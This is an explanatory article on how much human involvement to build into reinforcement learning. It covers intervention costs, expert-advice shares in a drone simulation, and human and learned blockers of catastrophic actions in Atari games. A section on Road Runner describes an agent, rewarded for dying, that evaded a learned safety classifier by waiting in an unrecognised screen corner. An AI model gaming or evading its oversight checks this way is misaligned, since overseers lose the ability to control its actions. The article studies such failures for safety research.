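# How much human involvement to build into reinforcement learning: cases and criteria

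## Where people enter the training loop, and how their involvement is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers and companies have applied the method to board games, robots, recommender systems and language models.

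Once an engineer has written the reward, reinforcement learning can in principle run without human involvement, but people often stay involved. They show the agent how to do a task, correct it, judge what it produces, or stop it before it breaks something. Reinforcement learning with this kind of input during training or operation is called human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, and its designers must decide how much input to ask for. Human time is slow and expensive compared with computer time, but without human input the agent may learn the wrong behavior or cause damage while learning the right one.

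### A grid with lava in it

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy world small enough to follow by hand, in which an agent moves around a grid of cells. The goal cell gives a reward of +1, a few lava pits give −200, and all other cells give 0. The *state* is the cell the agent is in, and the *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. After each action, the environment (here, the grid and its rules) returns a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats.

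The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives, for every state, the probability of each possible action. In large systems a neural network plays this part. Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

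Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the *value* of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a good policy, a cell next to the goal has value 1, a cell two moves away 0.9, and a cell three moves away 0.81. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect from taking it now and acting well afterwards, so a move that earns no immediate reward can still be the right one.

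The agent starts without a map, so it has to try moves whose results it cannot predict, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to move at random a fixed fraction of the time, say one step in five, and otherwise take the best move found so far. An agent standing beside a single lava pit then falls in with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 through exploration alone. The average penalty is 10 per visit, ten times what the goal is worth. These falls do no harm in a simulation, but someone has to worry about them when the agent is a real robot.

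### What people supply

Human input can enter this cycle at almost any point.

| Input | In the lava grid | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Task and reward design | An engineer chooses the cells, the moves, the +1 and the −200 | The definitions of state, action and reward, before training |
| Demonstration | A person steers to the goal while the system records | The policy's training data |
| Advice | An expert suggests "down", or adds a small bonus for it | The agent's choice of action, or its reward, during training |
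| Intervention | A person blocks a step into lava, or takes over the controls | Between the agent's action and the environment |
| Comparison | A person watches two routes and picks the better | The reward, by way of a reward model (a network that learns to predict such judgments) |
| Approval of an action | The agent proposes a move and waits for a yes | Between action and environment, at every step that needs consent |
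| Approval or stopping of a run | A person declares the agent ready, or halts training | Outside the cycle, which it switches on or off |

A simpler arrangement would have a person score every action in place of the reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this seldom works because it takes too much effort, learning stalls while the agent waits for each score, and people struggle to score consistently. Demonstrating a task requires skill that judging the agent's behavior does not, but a demonstration usually provides more information than a judgment. A single comparison provides very little information, so a designer who relies on comparisons needs many of them.

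More computation can't replace some kinds of human input. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that has already been trained in general surroundings but still has to learn where its new owners keep things. More simulation won't teach it this, because the information has to come from the owners.

### Four phases

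Human involvement can also be sorted by when it happens. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four phases. During development, specialists define the problem, the states, the actions and the reward. During learning, people who know the task supply feedback, advice, preferences and demonstrations. During evaluation, experts test the trained agent for weaknesses and decide whether it is ready for use. During deployment, developers choose whether the agent goes on learning, keeps a fixed policy, or retrains when its surroundings change, while customers and users decide where to use it. The phases can repeat, and a poor evaluation may lead to more training or a new definition of the problem.

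Retzlaff and colleagues give the example of a forestry robot that has to identify tree species, cross difficult ground and deal with bystanders. Its designers might need no human help during learning if a good simulator exists, but a great deal during evaluation, before the robot drives near people.

They go further and argue that all reinforcement learning is human-in-the-loop, even where the finished agent works alone. Taken literally, this makes the label useless for telling systems apart, since somebody always wrote the reward. But it is a fair reminder that people can leave earlier human work out of the count. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. The work of writing those functions was done earlier and doesn't appear in the results. In a real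 application, Roy notes, how engineers specify the reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds. A claim of "no human input" therefore tends to mean no input during the learning phase.

### A person between the agent and the environment

Many methods for human input work with only one learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues designed the *protocol program* to work with any algorithm, without requiring knowledge of how the agent works internally. The program takes the agent's usual place in the loop, receiving the state and reward from the environment and returning an action. It can consult both the agent and a person before it acts. The person can change the state the agent sees, the action that reaches the environment, the reward the agent receives, or any combination of these.

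Suppose the agent in the lava grid is in a cell with lava to its right and chooses "right". The program checks the move with the person, who rejects it. The program then blocks the move by sending nothing to the environment. It tells the agent that it is still in the same cell and gives it a reward of −200 or worse. This signal doesn't show that a person stepped in, but it makes the agent less likely to try the move again. The program also stores the pair of cell and move so that it can block the move by itself next time. In a small grid, the person can leave once the agent has tried each fatal move once.

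The same scheme covers approval of a whole run. The program keeps the agent inside a simulator until the person says it is ready, then connects it to the real environment.

If the danger is large, a person needs only a rough idea of each action's value to block the dangerous actions. Suppose the person's estimates are never off by more than $\beta$, and the program blocks only actions whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate. Then it never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. Any action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers one action at a time, and small errors can add up over many steps. In the lava grid, an adviser whose estimates are off by as much as 10 can still block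 every step into lava, because −200 is so far below the value of the other moves. But that adviser can't help the agent find the goal, because the safe moves differ in value by at most 1.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simple paddle game to which they had added a heavy penalty for exceeding a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, the agent trained without blocking played nearly as well as the one trained with it, but its total return over the whole run was around five times worse. Comparing only the final policies would therefore have missed most of the benefit. A program did the blocking instead of a person because, as Abel and colleagues explain, putting a human in the loop creates a huge amount of work and can slow training unacceptably.

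The generality also has drawbacks. An agent with no information about the protocol cannot ask the person useful questions. The person also cannot tailor advice to what the agent still has to learn without knowing something about the agent.

### Counting the involvement

The most common measure for robots and games is the *intervention rate*, the share of all steps in which a person, not the agent, is in control. For methods built on comparisons or ratings, the natural measure is the number of judgments. Hours of human time can be used for any method if someone records them. None of these measures shows who decides when the person steps in. In a *human-gated* system, the person decides and therefore has to keep watching, while a *system-gated* one signals when it needs help.

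These measures can disagree badly. Take three invented systems, each of which trains for ten hours.

| System | Steps under human control | Judgments | Human hours | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a person watching throughout | 2% | 0 | 10 | The person |
| Robot that calls for help | 5% | 0 | 1.5 | The machine |
| Agent that learns from comparisons | 0% | 1,200 | 6.7 | The machine |

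The second robot hands over control for 5% of ten hours, which is 30 minutes. It calls for a person 30 times, and each time the person spends a minute breaking off other work and another minute getting back to it, which adds an hour. Its intervention rate is more than twice the first robot's, but it takes less than a sixth as many hours of human time. In the third system nobody touches the controls, but making 1,200 comparisons at 20 seconds each takes most of a working day.

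Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put the cost of switching into a formula. They work in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human actions without a reward, but the accounting carries over. The burden on the person is

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of times control changes hands, $L$ the time each change takes, and $D$ the number of actions the person performs, at one unit of time per action. A person who takes over ten times for two actions each spends $20L + 20$ units. A person who takes over twice for ten actions each spends $4L + 20$. Both perform 20 actions, so in runs of equal length the intervention rate is identical. With $L = 5$ the burdens are 120 and 40.

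This case arose in a simulated cloth-smoothing task, where the LazyDAgger method needed fewer changes of control than the older SafeDAgger method but more actions from the supervisor. Which method burdens the supervisor less depends on $L$. A supervisor already at the controls would prefer SafeDAgger, while one who has to walk across a warehouse to reach them would prefer LazyDAgger.

With many robots, the main question becomes who decides when a person intervenes. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, argue that human-gated control, where people make that decision, does not scale to large fleets because people tire and cannot focus on many robots at once. They score a fleet by its *return on human effort*, which is total reward divided by total human time, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots, their rule for choosing which robot gets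 help scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives they tested. The rule initially leaves stuck robots idle so that people spend their time on demonstrations that improve the policy for the whole fleet instead of on resets.

Maximizing reward per hour of human help can favor a fleet with a lower net reward, though. A fleet that earns 10 units of reward with one hour of help scores 10 per hour, while one that earns 50 with ten hours scores 5. If we subtract 2 units for each hour of help, the first fleet nets 8 and the second nets 30.

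### Putting a price on human input

The alternative is to subtract. Let $G$ be the return from the task, $N$ the number of human inputs and $c$ the price of one input in units of reward. The designer then wants the largest value of

$$J = \mathbb{E}[G] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study this objective for an agent that sees its reward only at the steps where it pays for a look.

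The best amount of human help can fall between none and the maximum, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that an agent with no help earns 0, a perfect one earns 100, and each human answer halves the remaining gap. If each answer carries a penalty of 5, the net result for zero to five answers is 0, 45, 65, 72.5, 73.75 and 71.9. Four answers are best, because the fifth adds only 3.1, less than its penalty. With a penalty of 60, the best number is zero, because even the first answer adds only 50. With no penalty, the designer should keep asking for as long as the answers help at all. Krueger and colleagues describe the same two extremes: an agent that never asks learns nothing about its rewards, but when the penalty is very high, the best plan may be to act on the initial guess and never ask.

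Designers who find it odd to assign a penalty to each consultation with a person may prefer to set a consultation budget. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the adviser is a stronger AI model rather than a person, but the same mathematics applies. Maximising success minus a fixed penalty per consultation is a relaxed version of maximising success within a consultation budget, and a higher penalty corresponds to a tighter budget.

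The formula also helps determine where the agent should ask questions. A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with a path that runs straight for a while and then forks. The agent has to walk the straight part anyway, so only questions about the fork are worth asking.

Krueger and colleagues study when to ask, using an agent that chooses repeatedly among a few options with fixed average rewards. This agent does best to ask for a while and then stop for good. If a question isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round, when the agent has the same information and less time to use the answer. The order is reversed in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which deals with agents that share a person's limited attention. There, an agent stuck on a missing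 requirement does best to search for it alone until it has failed a certain number of times, and then ask.

None of this is easy to calculate in practice. In most real problems, unlike my halving example, one more answer usually leaves the agent's preferred option unchanged. A method that considers only the next question will then estimate the value of asking as near zero and stop too early, even when ten answers together would have changed the choice. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 simulated environments and a range of penalties for using the expert. No method was best in every case, and all fell well short of the best achievable policy. The test was hard because the agents could not practise with the expert beforehand. The experts were programs, and each step of their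 help carried the same penalty, whereas the value of a person's time varies. Krueger and colleagues note that being on call is a burden even before anyone asks a question.

The formula also counts only the harms that the reward includes, a limit that matters most for safety. If the engineer of the lava grid forgot to include the −200 penalty for stepping into lava, the formula would count that step as harmless and assign no value to having a person prevent it.

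## A drone simulation that varied the share of expert advice

*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which simulated drones were trained to defend a restricted area with different amounts of expert advice. The paper concludes that the amount should be neither too large nor too small. This is similar to the made-up example above, where each human answer halved the remaining gap and the best number of answers lay between none and the maximum. The experiment's results give good reason to include some advice, but much weaker reason to think that a lot of it does harm.

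### The task

The defenders win if they disable every attacker before any of them comes within 100 metres of the area's centre. A defender must get within 10 metres of an attacker to disable it. The sensors report positions with some error and miss one detection in twenty.

The control system has three layers. In the top layer, a human supervisor can override everything below. The middle layer assigns each defender an attacker to chase, and Arabneydi and colleagues used a fixed rule that picks the closest one. Only the bottom layer learns, taking the position of the assigned attacker relative to the defender and outputting a speed and a direction. The reward rises as defenders get closer to dangerous attackers, with a bonus for disabling one.

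### How the advice enters

Training uses two neural networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of an action. A drone normally follows its policy, but on a shrinking fraction of steps it explores. On those steps it takes the action an expert recommends with a set probability, and otherwise adds random noise to its own chosen action.

The program keeps steps the expert chose in one store and steps the agent chose in another. It updates the networks using batches of steps drawn from both stores. Arabneydi and colleagues define the *advice probability* as the chance of drawing from the expert's store.

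This lets the designer separately set how often the agent follows the expert while exploring and what share of each batch comes from the expert's store. Suppose the agent explores on 30% of steps and follows the expert on a fifth of those. The expert then controls 6% of all steps, but the program can still draw half of every batch from the expert's store by reusing records. Only raising the first setting takes more of the expert's time. Arabneydi and colleagues describe their experiments as using advice 10% or 20% "of the time", which could refer to either setting.

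A further number, $\beta$, sets the balance between learning from reward and imitation. In simplified form, training adjusts the actor to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = -\beta\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + (1-\beta)\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is a stored state, $a$ the action stored with it, $\pi(s)$ the action the policy would take now, and $Q$ the critic's estimate of that action's value. The first term falls when the policy picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the second falls when the policy moves closer to the stored action. With $\beta = 1$ the agent learns from reward alone, and with $\beta = 0$ it only imitates. (The published formula has the stored action $a$ in the first term as well. The policy cannot change a stored action, so that term would teach it nothing. The version here follows the usual practice.)

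To see what $\beta$ does, suppose the best steering angle in some state is 1.0, the expert always steers 0.6, and the critic's estimate falls with the square of the distance from 1.0. The loss is then smallest at $\beta + 0.6(1-\beta)$. The policy therefore settles on 0.8 when $\beta = 0.5$, which is better than the expert, and on 0.6 when $\beta = 0$, which copies the expert's error.

### Results at 10%, 20% and 100%

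Each training run consisted of 1,000 trials, each a simulated attack from a random starting position. Most trials lasted a few hundred time steps. Arabneydi and colleagues saved the model after every ten trials and repeated the training run ten times. They then tested the saved models in varied settings and recorded the success rate, the share of tests the defenders won.

Using expert advice 10% of the time gave higher success rates and faster training than using none. At 20%, the success rate rose further and varied less. Arabneydi and colleagues suggest that advice points training in a useful direction, so it gets stuck on poor solutions less often. At 100%, which they call full imitation, the outcome depended heavily on the training configurations and the advice, and the drones performed poorly in the test configurations. The researchers attribute this to the agent never having a chance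 to explore. The paper plots the 10% and 20% results but describes the 100% result only in words.

Consistent results from three nearby settings support the claim that too little advice hurts, but the claim that too much hurts rests on a single setting far from the others. The paper reports no results between 20% and 100%, so the best share could be 25% or 95%.

When the share of expert advice rose from 10% to 20%, the agent still learned from reward. At 100% it stopped learning from reward, so the poor result may come from that change rather than the amount of advice. Separating the two explanations would require a test the simulation lacked, in which an agent receives advice at every step and still learns from reward.

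Changing the learning method can make that much difference by itself. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator recorded partial demonstrations that never reached the goal. Two learning methods given these recordings converged in none of six runs, while a third converged in five of six.

An older simulation, described in *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), fills part of the gap. An agent in a grid learned from reward and also followed advice 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The more advice it followed, the more reward it earned and the shorter its routes were. But the adviser was a program with an answer prepared for every square, so it is hard to see how more of its advice could have done harm.

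Arabneydi and colleagues didn't use a person as the expert in training either. They used a hand-written algorithm and an already trained agent, which they plan to replace with people later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial check on that substitution, since the two teams overlap and the simulators are similar. Islam and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations from 11 people and 500 from a trained agent, and found no significant difference in how well new agents learned from the two sets. But the comparison used only five training runs, and the researchers kept only the episodes that the demonstrator won. People won about 64% of the time, so this filter removed a lot of bad play.

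Live advice is not filtered this way. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people corrected simulated robots during training, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An agent that copies such advice at every step will also copy many mistakes, so too much advice could start to do harm earlier with real people than it did with the programs.

### The decoy attack

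Arabneydi and colleagues also put a person in charge of a trained system. In this scenario, five drones defend a restricted area against three attackers. The two attackers closest to the area are decoys, and the third is the real threat. The decoys fooled the trained drones, and the defence failed. When a human operator stepped in, the defenders won.

The paper presents this failure as evidence for the importance of human experience and awareness of context, but the cause is probably simpler. The middle layer sends each defender after the closest enemy, and a decoy exploits that rule. Training did not change the rule, so changing the share of advice during training would probably not have helped. An engineer might have prevented the failure with a different rule, such as requiring at least one defender on every attacker, which is possible with five defenders and three attackers.

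A single demonstration shows that a person can rescue this system from this attack, but not how often that would work or whether an operator with no warning of the decoys would spot them in time. The operator might also make things worse in ordinary attacks by overriding good decisions, but nobody measured that.

In a companion demonstration, however, fifty defenders trained with 20% advice quickly beat a hundred attackers. Arabneydi and colleagues remark that no human operator could have done this in real time, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, a person is useful against an unusual attack but of little use against a large one. The supervisor would still have to watch everything to know which kind of attack was under way.

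### Varying the quantity with real people

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) comes close to the missing experiment for low shares of advice. One human adviser guided an agent across a grid of ice and holes, with advice quotas of 5% and 10%. The agent did better with either quota than with no advice, and at 10% it typically matched its performance with a synthetic adviser. This agrees with the lower half of the drone result, although the study involved only one adviser and a toy problem.

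The best evidence with human data for the upper half is older. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) gave agents tasks in a simulated 3D world where a reward comes only after a long chain of steps, such as finding a bat, knocking a ball off a stand and using the ball to open a door. Three people supplied 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers kept the demonstrations fixed and varied only the share of training data drawn from them, testing four shares on six tasks with five runs each.

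A demonstration share of 1 in 256 worked best on four tasks, and all four shares did about equally well on the other two. Each batch held 32 sequences, so that share amounts to one human sequence every eight batches. Without demonstrations, the agent earned no reward on any task, and an agent that only imitated the same demonstrations learned none of the tasks. Performance therefore peaked between no demonstrations and only demonstrations, and most of this comparison kept the learning method the same. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that a larger share makes the agent fit the demonstrations too closely.

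The best share of expert advice in the drone study, about 20%, doesn't carry over to other systems. In *DexStitch* (2026), a robot learned by imitation from a mixture of recordings made by people steering it and synthetic data derived from videos of people. Its success rate was 10% when half the mixture came from steering, 77.5% when nine tenths did, and 50% when all of it did.

The people in Gulcehre and colleagues' study did the same amount of work whichever share the researchers chose, because human time depends on the number of demonstrations. That number had a different effect from the share. On one task, the demonstrators themselves succeeded only 54% of the time, and the agent failed with their 100 demonstrations. After the researchers collected 30 more, every run solved the task. Islam and colleagues also found that number and share had different effects, although their demonstrations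 came from a trained agent. Changing the share from 30% to 50% or 70% made no significant difference, but performance improved when they increased the number of demonstrations from 2,500 to 5,000, and again at 10,000. They suspect that larger sets help because they cover more situations.

*RoboTurk* (2018) tested how the number of human demonstrations affects reinforcement learning, using demonstrations from a crowd of operators. The largest set, 1,000 demonstrations, gave the best average performance on both tasks, although some agents trained with 10 did as well as agents trained with 100. Three robot studies from 2026, *OpenHLM*, *FOMI* and *Beyond Policy Patches*, varied the number of demonstrations more finely, but they used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning.

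| Study | Measure | Result by number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenHLM* | Task progress | 5: 42%; 10: 67%; 20: 76%; 40: 84% |
| *FOMI* | Success rate | 25: 42.0%; 50: 59.1%; 100: 78.4% |
| *Beyond Policy Patches*, clearing a table | Success rate | 100: 20.0%; 150: 26.7%; 300: 30.0% |
| *Beyond Policy Patches*, inserting a peg with two arms | Success rate | 50, 100, 200 and 300: 0% |

None of these results gets worse as the number of demonstrations grows. In the first row, each extra demonstration adds 5 points at the start but only 0.4 points at the end. The table-clearing figures come from 30 trials per setting, so the rise from 20% to 30% is three more successes and could be due to chance. On the peg task, six times as many demonstrations made no difference.

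Collecting too many demonstrations, then, seems to waste labour but not make the agent worse. The formula in the previous section describes this situation, where the best amount of human input is limited because each input has a price. The drone study's warning about over-training is instead about how heavily the training relies on the advice it already has.

When human labour is limited, the kind of input can matter as much as the number of inputs. At the collection speeds reported in *FOMI*, half an hour yields about 50 demonstrations recorded without a robot, or 25 recorded by steering one. The 25 steered demonstrations gave a higher success rate, 70.5% compared with 59.1%, but recording them ties up a robot. Islam and colleagues compared 500 human demonstrations with 500 episodes in which people corrected an already trained agent. New agents learned significantly faster from the corrections,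 passing 80% success within 1,000 episodes, while an agent without help needed at least 3,500. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration when correcting, but this method requires first training an agent that is good enough to correct.

The best amount of advice may also change during training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) isolated feedback frequency in simulated robot-arm tasks and found no single ideal value. Their results suggest changing the frequency as the agent improves. An experiment that holds advice at 10% or 20% throughout cannot test this.

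## Atari games in which a person blocked dangerous actions

The drone researchers could choose how often an expert gave advice because a mistake in a simulator does no damage. Where even one mistake is unacceptable, someone has to check every action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari video games and made one of the first careful estimates of how much human time it takes.

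"Trial without Error" calls an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. A self-driving car can be allowed to drive too slowly while it learns, but never to hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot prevent all catastrophic actions, because an agent that explores will sometimes try them.

### From a human overseer to a classifier

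At first a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, along with the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a large penalty in place of its normal reward. Two of the researchers did this for about four and a half hours. Abel and colleagues had described much the same arrangement but used a program as the overseer.

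The system recorded each frame, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and used these records to train a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict the person's decisions. The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold blocks nearly all dangerous actions but also many harmless ones, so the researchers started with a low threshold and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

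The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place permanently because an agent that is still exploring may try a dangerous action at any time.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as one.

| Game | Event that counted as a catastrophe | Result under oversight |
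|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, but agents still died 100 times in every million frames. Blocking did not appear to slow learning in any of the games.

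Saunders and colleagues also applied the Pong Blocker to agents with different network designs, to one with a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone. One person watching for an afternoon can therefore protect many training runs, at least when the danger is this simple.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

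In Road Runner, the agent runs from a Coyote and collects points. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so an agent can score more by dying at a precise moment and repeating part of Level 1. The agent is therefore rewarded for getting past the Blocker.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

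Saunders and colleagues found labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They corrected the labels in 20 minutes, a small fraction of the time they had spent watching, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The failure also shows why a long safe period is weak evidence that a learned blocker is reliable. An exploring agent reaches many unusual situations, and if the Blocker misses a dangerous action that earns a high reward in one of them, training makes the agent repeat it.

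### Why a penalty was not enough

Blocking would be unnecessary if an agent could learn from penalties alone and soon stop causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a comparison agent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards it only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score the agent could achieve, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. The Space Invaders test was weaker because the learning algorithm cut every reward and penalty to 1 point. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but their rate did not appear to fall to zero.

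There were two likely explanations. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally pick a bad one. Or it might forget the danger, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Once an agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties, and further training on that experience can overwrite what it learned.

To separate the effects of random choice and learning, the researchers counted how many catastrophes the Pong agent trained with blocking attempted per episode with each turned on or off.

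| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice on | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Random choice off | 0.079 | 0 |

Turning off random choice alone raised the catastrophe rate, while turning off learning lowered it. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 as training went on. This is strong evidence for forgetting, although it comes from one game. Freezing the agent would solve the problem but end its training, so an agent that keeps learning needs something to block its dangerous actions for as long as it learns.

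### What the oversight cost

The person has to keep watching until the records contain enough catastrophic actions to train the Blocker. If the person takes $t$ seconds per observation and the training set needs $N_{\text{all}}$ observations, the total time is

$$C = t \times N_{\text{all}}$$

Most observations are safe. Let $\rho$ be the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. Then $N_{\text{all}} = \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$, and

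$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and training the Blocker required 120 of these attempts. The person therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which is a little over two minutes per attempted catastrophe.

The examples came this quickly because an untrained agent constantly makes mistakes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues ask what would have happened if they had started with an agent that already made so few mistakes, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game. They might still have wanted a Blocker, since they couldn't be sure the agent would make as few in the new game. But each example would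 take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, and all 120 would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

Collecting examples of danger therefore takes more human time with a safer agent, because each hour of watching yields fewer of them. An agent that learns faster can also increase the time needed, since it stops making mistakes sooner. A quicker overseer can reduce this time, but even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, overseeing the careful agent would take two weeks.

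Examples are also slow to collect when the danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent of that time might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues say that overseeing the agent would take at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

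These figures are rough. The formula assumes $N_{\text{cat}}$ is known, but nobody knows how many examples are enough until the Blocker has faced a persistent agent. If there are several kinds of danger, the Blocker also needs examples of each.

The intervention rate would leave out most of this work. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a person first demonstrated how to land a simulated drone, then watched it fly and took over when necessary. This method needed 32% less human data than demonstrations alone to reach the same performance. But the person had to watch every flight, including the parts that produced no data.

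### When blocking can work, and how to make it cheaper

The environment has to be slow enough for a person to step in. Researchers can slow down an Atari game but not traffic, and slowing a game may leave the agent with too little experience to learn much. The danger also has to be recognisable, first to the person and then to a classifier that must miss almost no dangerous actions.

The third condition is that someone can still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can turn back. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can save the point. Driving has both kinds of danger. Saunders and colleagues used only the first kind, so their overseers needed no skill at the games.

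Several of the proposed remedies reduce a factor in the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers $N_{\text{cat}}$, and it might need fewer if people also explained why an action was catastrophic. An agent that seeks out danger early on, while a person is there to block its dangerous actions, lowers $\rho$. The person could also take breaks when the agent is far from danger and return when it enters an unfamiliar area, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. These breaks would require a detector that never overlooks a new danger. If the environment allows delays, the system could hold back a suspicious action until a person has time to judge it.

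Another proposal is an agent that learns a model of its environment and can predict a catastrophe without causing one. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire and the other with water. The agent learned to predict the result of each move, planned with those predictions, and later switched to ordinary reinforcement learning. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a learned blocker took over.

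| Catastrophes during training | Standard agent | Standard agent with blocker | Planning agent | Planning agent with blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with fire | 162 | 54 | 49 | 7 |
| Island surrounded by water | 188 | 157 | 100 | 22 |

Planning and blocking each reduced accidents, and combining them reduced accidents most, but some still happened in both worlds. On the island, the blocker trained on the planning agent's moves caught every dangerous move in a separate test set after 1,000 steps of human labels, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. One likely reason is that the agent's behaviour changed after the person left, so it reached situations unlike those in the test set. The Road Runner Blocker had the same weakness.

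Newer work on robots gives a learned system more to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to hand control back, while a person remains as a safety backup.

### Asking for help only when needed

An agent that calls for help could spare the person most of the watching. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022) built such an agent for simulated tasks with *irreversible* states, which an agent can't leave without outside help. For example, a robot arm might knock a mug out of reach. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is irreversible, and the agent calls for a person when that probability is above 50%.

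The person then resets the scene and labels the recent steps as reversible or irreversible. Every step after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find where the change happens by checking the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten checks. Training then gives a low value to actions that lead into irreversible states, so the agent learns to avoid them.

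In two object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 calls in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. One of these tasks, inserting a peg, also needed about 2,100 labels. At ten seconds per label, that would take about six hours, whereas watching 3 million steps at the Pong rate would take 28 days.

However, this agent calls for help only after it has made the mistake. That is acceptable when a person can undo the mistake, such as by picking up a mug, but not when the agent has injured a pedestrian. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise them and the agent may call for help much too late. They left tests on real robots to future work.

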